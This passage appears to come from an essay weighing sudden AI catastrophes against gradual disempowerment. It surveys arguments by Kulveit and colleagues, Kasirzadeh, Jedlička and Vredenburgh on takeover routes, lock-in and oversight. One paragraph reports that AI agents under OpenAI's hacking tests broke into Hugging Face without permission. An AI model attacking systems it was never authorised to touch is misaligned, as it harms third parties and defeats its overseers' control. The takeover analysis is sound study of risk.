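*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a strict test for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of regaining it. Depending on machines or temporarily handing over decisions is not enough, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. The table applies this test to the main claims.

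| Claimed loss | What would stop people reversing it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, surveillance and unstable markets, before any trigger | Kasirzadeh describes growing weakness but no permanent barrier | A list of harms |
| The same harms, followed by a global collapse | War and the failure of the institutions needed for recovery | A route, if the collapse is as deep as she supposes |
| AI replaces most paid work | Competition between firms and countries | Part of a route, since voters could still tax and regulate |
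| AI also replaces officials, police and soldiers | Rulers no longer need anyone's cooperation | The clearest route |

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state depends heavily on an analogy with countries whose governments get most of their money from oil. Such governments have less need to tax people, and many political scientists think this makes them less accountable, though the evidence is disputed. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained a democracy since.

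Kulveit and colleagues also exaggerate when they say that institutions have served human interests reliably "only because" they needed people's participation. Slave-owning economies needed the labour of enslaved people and gave them no say. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. A defender could answer that pensioners live in societies where governments still need everyone else, and that no society has ever been able to do without nearly all its workers. That is true, but it also means that no past case can show what would happen if a society could.

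In the most detailed recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group model feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would check it. People who lose their jobs or freedoms usually fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions, so a single worldwide slide is unlikely.

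Resistance does not always correct the harm, though. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with AI surveillance and automated forces could stop a revolt before it grew. Protest therefore has a good chance of changing policy if millions of people lose their jobs while governments still rely on human police and soldiers, but a much smaller chance if the security forces are automated first. Sharma and colleagues, who measured disempowerment in conversations with Claude, expect people to compete first with human workers who use AI, and only later with AI agents working alone. That order would leave more time for resistance, although competition between armies could reverse it.

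Losing influence over AI systems might also matter less than losing the things people want influence for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the literature on loss of control "diverse and divided" and describes how humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. A passenger, for instance, can choose a destination without flying the plane. But this works only while the passenger can choose another airline or get off, so it depends on whether people can reverse the arrangement.

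Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible route to permanent loss, but it requires AI systems that can replace people almost everywhere. Many harms on the longer academic lists, such as less varied stories or weaker skills, would not come close to causing such a loss by themselves. Someone who wants those harms on a short list has to argue that they are bad enough in their own right.

### The case for the present emphasis

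The strongest reason to put sudden catastrophes first is that people may not get a second chance. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol and most CFCs, though only after great damage. An engineered plague that killed most of humanity would leave no similar opportunity to correct the mistake. If slow harms usually allow correction and the worst sudden ones don't, even a small probability of a sudden catastrophe can justify a large effort to prevent it.

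Developers can also run definite tests for sudden catastrophes before release, such as whether a model helps people make a virus. If they had to assess whether each model would weaken democracy too, they might produce a long, vague document and learn very little.

The dangers on the short lists are also no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had no permission to attack a real company. The break-in was far less serious than the disasters the lists describe, but it showed that AI agents can carry out a real attack that nobody ordered, which makes loss of control hard to dismiss as science fiction.

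The response was also quick, as it was after the Bayway deaths. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and by the end of August OpenAI and outside investigators had published reports on it. Critics of the short lists could take this as a sign that sudden harms get attention without much help. But a larger attack could have done its damage before anyone investigated, so a quick response does not replace testing beforehand.

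Finally, existing regulators may already be dealing with a slow harm. A biological weapons specialist at an AI company is also probably more useful testing models for risks from those weapons than writing about wages. But no regulator is responsible for preventing the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### When there is less time than it seems

The claim that slow harms leave time to correct them assumes that people will notice the harm while they can still act. With asbestos, even a complete ban could not help people who had already breathed in the fibres. A slow harm can also become locked in when people have built so much around a choice that reversing it is very expensive.

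Jedlička uses railways to explain lock-in. Britain set its track width by law in 1846, and the choice still shapes its railways. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before the Civil War, and the Union victory helped one become the standard. But lock-in can be expensive but not permanent. Railways in the American South converted thousands of miles of track to almost the standard width over two days in 1886.

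Dependence on AI could be hard to reverse because people might lose the ability to do the work themselves. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once people expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to train for it. Firms that stop hiring beginners today will have fewer experienced workers in fifteen years, even if they want more by then. Rebuilding the lost skills could take a generation, but it would still be possible as long as some people who could teach them were alive.

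Gradual disempowerment might also happen quickly. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He placed most of that probability in the 2030s. This is one person's judgement, with no published calculation, and many forecasters expect AI to develop much more slowly. But anyone who takes fast AI development seriously when assessing the risk of plagues and cyberattacks can't assume that gradual disempowerment would leave decades to respond.

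Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk with a financial crisis to explain why smaller accidents may not serve as warnings. For decades banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortages did not lead to stricter rules. The system seemed sound until reserves had fallen so low that a shock could spread through it.

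After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks relied much more on stress tests, in which they calculate whether banks would survive a shock such as a collapse in house prices. Vredenburgh thinks societies need similar tests of their vulnerability to AI. A government could test whether its hospitals could treat patients for a week if their AI systems failed. This would be much easier than predicting when such a failure would happen, and it would directly measure the resilience in Kasirzadeh's model, at least for one institution.

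Vredenburgh also doubts that the precautionary principle would solve the problem, because the result depends on how many decisions an official considers together. Suppose a rule forbids any decision with more than a 1% chance of disaster, and each new use of AI adds a 0.01% chance. The rule would allow each use, but after 1,000 uses the total chance is about 9.5%, which the rule would forbid if an official applied it to the whole set. Cumulative effects assessment in the United States was meant to deal with this problem for rivers and land.

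She also objects to the alternative of releasing AI systems and waiting for an accident to change people's minds. A regulator who deliberately left safety rules loose, hoping for such an accident, would be using the victims as a means to an end. The accident would also have to be bad enough to produce a ban without ending humanity.

Slow harms can also weaken the people and institutions that would handle a sudden one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of gradual disempowerment to armed forces. Competition encourages each country to hand more decisions to AI, and the resulting operations become too fast and complicated for people to oversee. Human oversight matters because people have sometimes prevented disaster by refusing to follow procedure. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and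 the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. An automated system might have passed the warning on.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might do best by insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control. Loss of human control over nuclear weapons is a rare case of a slow change that is directly linked to an acute catastrophe and that a specific rule could prohibit. A list of AI risks could include it without including every effect of AI on society. Cases like falling trust in government are harder, because lower trust would plausibly make an epidemic more difficult to control but has many causes besides AI.

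These arguments support adding some slow harms to the short lists, especially those that are hard to reverse or that weaken a particular safeguard. The main obstacle at OpenAI would be its requirement that a danger be measurable. Relaxing that requirement for irreversible harms would at least let the company investigate them before reliable tests exist.

### Whether the two concerns compete for attention

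In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a critic of biased AI systems, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Many researchers on Gebru's side of the debate have complained that talk of extinction distracts the public from people whom AI is already harming. If they are right, emphasising some harms leads people to neglect others.

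Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their three experiments, published in 2025, had 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect people's worries in the short term, but the experiments did not test effects over years or on how legislators use their limited time.

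Research on other dangers suggests that people can pay less attention to a danger without worrying less about it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Matthew Sisco and colleagues tested psychologists' proposal that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear drives out an old one. They found little sign that people who worried more about the virus worried less about climate change. They did find signs of a finite pool of attention, since people thought and talked less about climate change while the pandemic dominated the news. So the public might remain concerned about slow harms from AI while hearing and saying less about them.

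Researchers also divide their attention. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers. Ethics papers concentrated more on injustice and harms AI systems were already causing, while safety papers concentrated on anticipating what more capable systems might do. Both groups were interested in transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

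A language model then scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. It classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, it classed 72 as coexisting politely with little exchange, 59 as trying to connect the two fields, and 32 as openly hostile. Ethics papers were more likely to be hostile, while safety papers were more likely to coexist or try to connect the fields.

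The two fields therefore mostly neglect each other, with very little open conflict. But the 95.4% figure probably exaggerates how much of this neglect is deliberate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a refusal to engage, yet the lowest score went to any paper that never mentioned the other field. A paper about testing a face-recognition system for bias might have no reason to discuss superintelligence. The figures also cannot show whether one field's growth took researchers or money from the other, because they cover what people wrote, not who funded it.

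Competition between harms is clearer on the short lists, where each added danger uses some of a company's limited staff and testing time. If a list grew too long, assessors might spend a few hours on each of thirty dangers and examine none of them well. No published study appears to have compared how companies divide their safety staff between sudden and slow harms, so outsiders can't tell how much weapons-related testing a company would give up if it also monitored a slow harm such as users' dependence on its chatbot.
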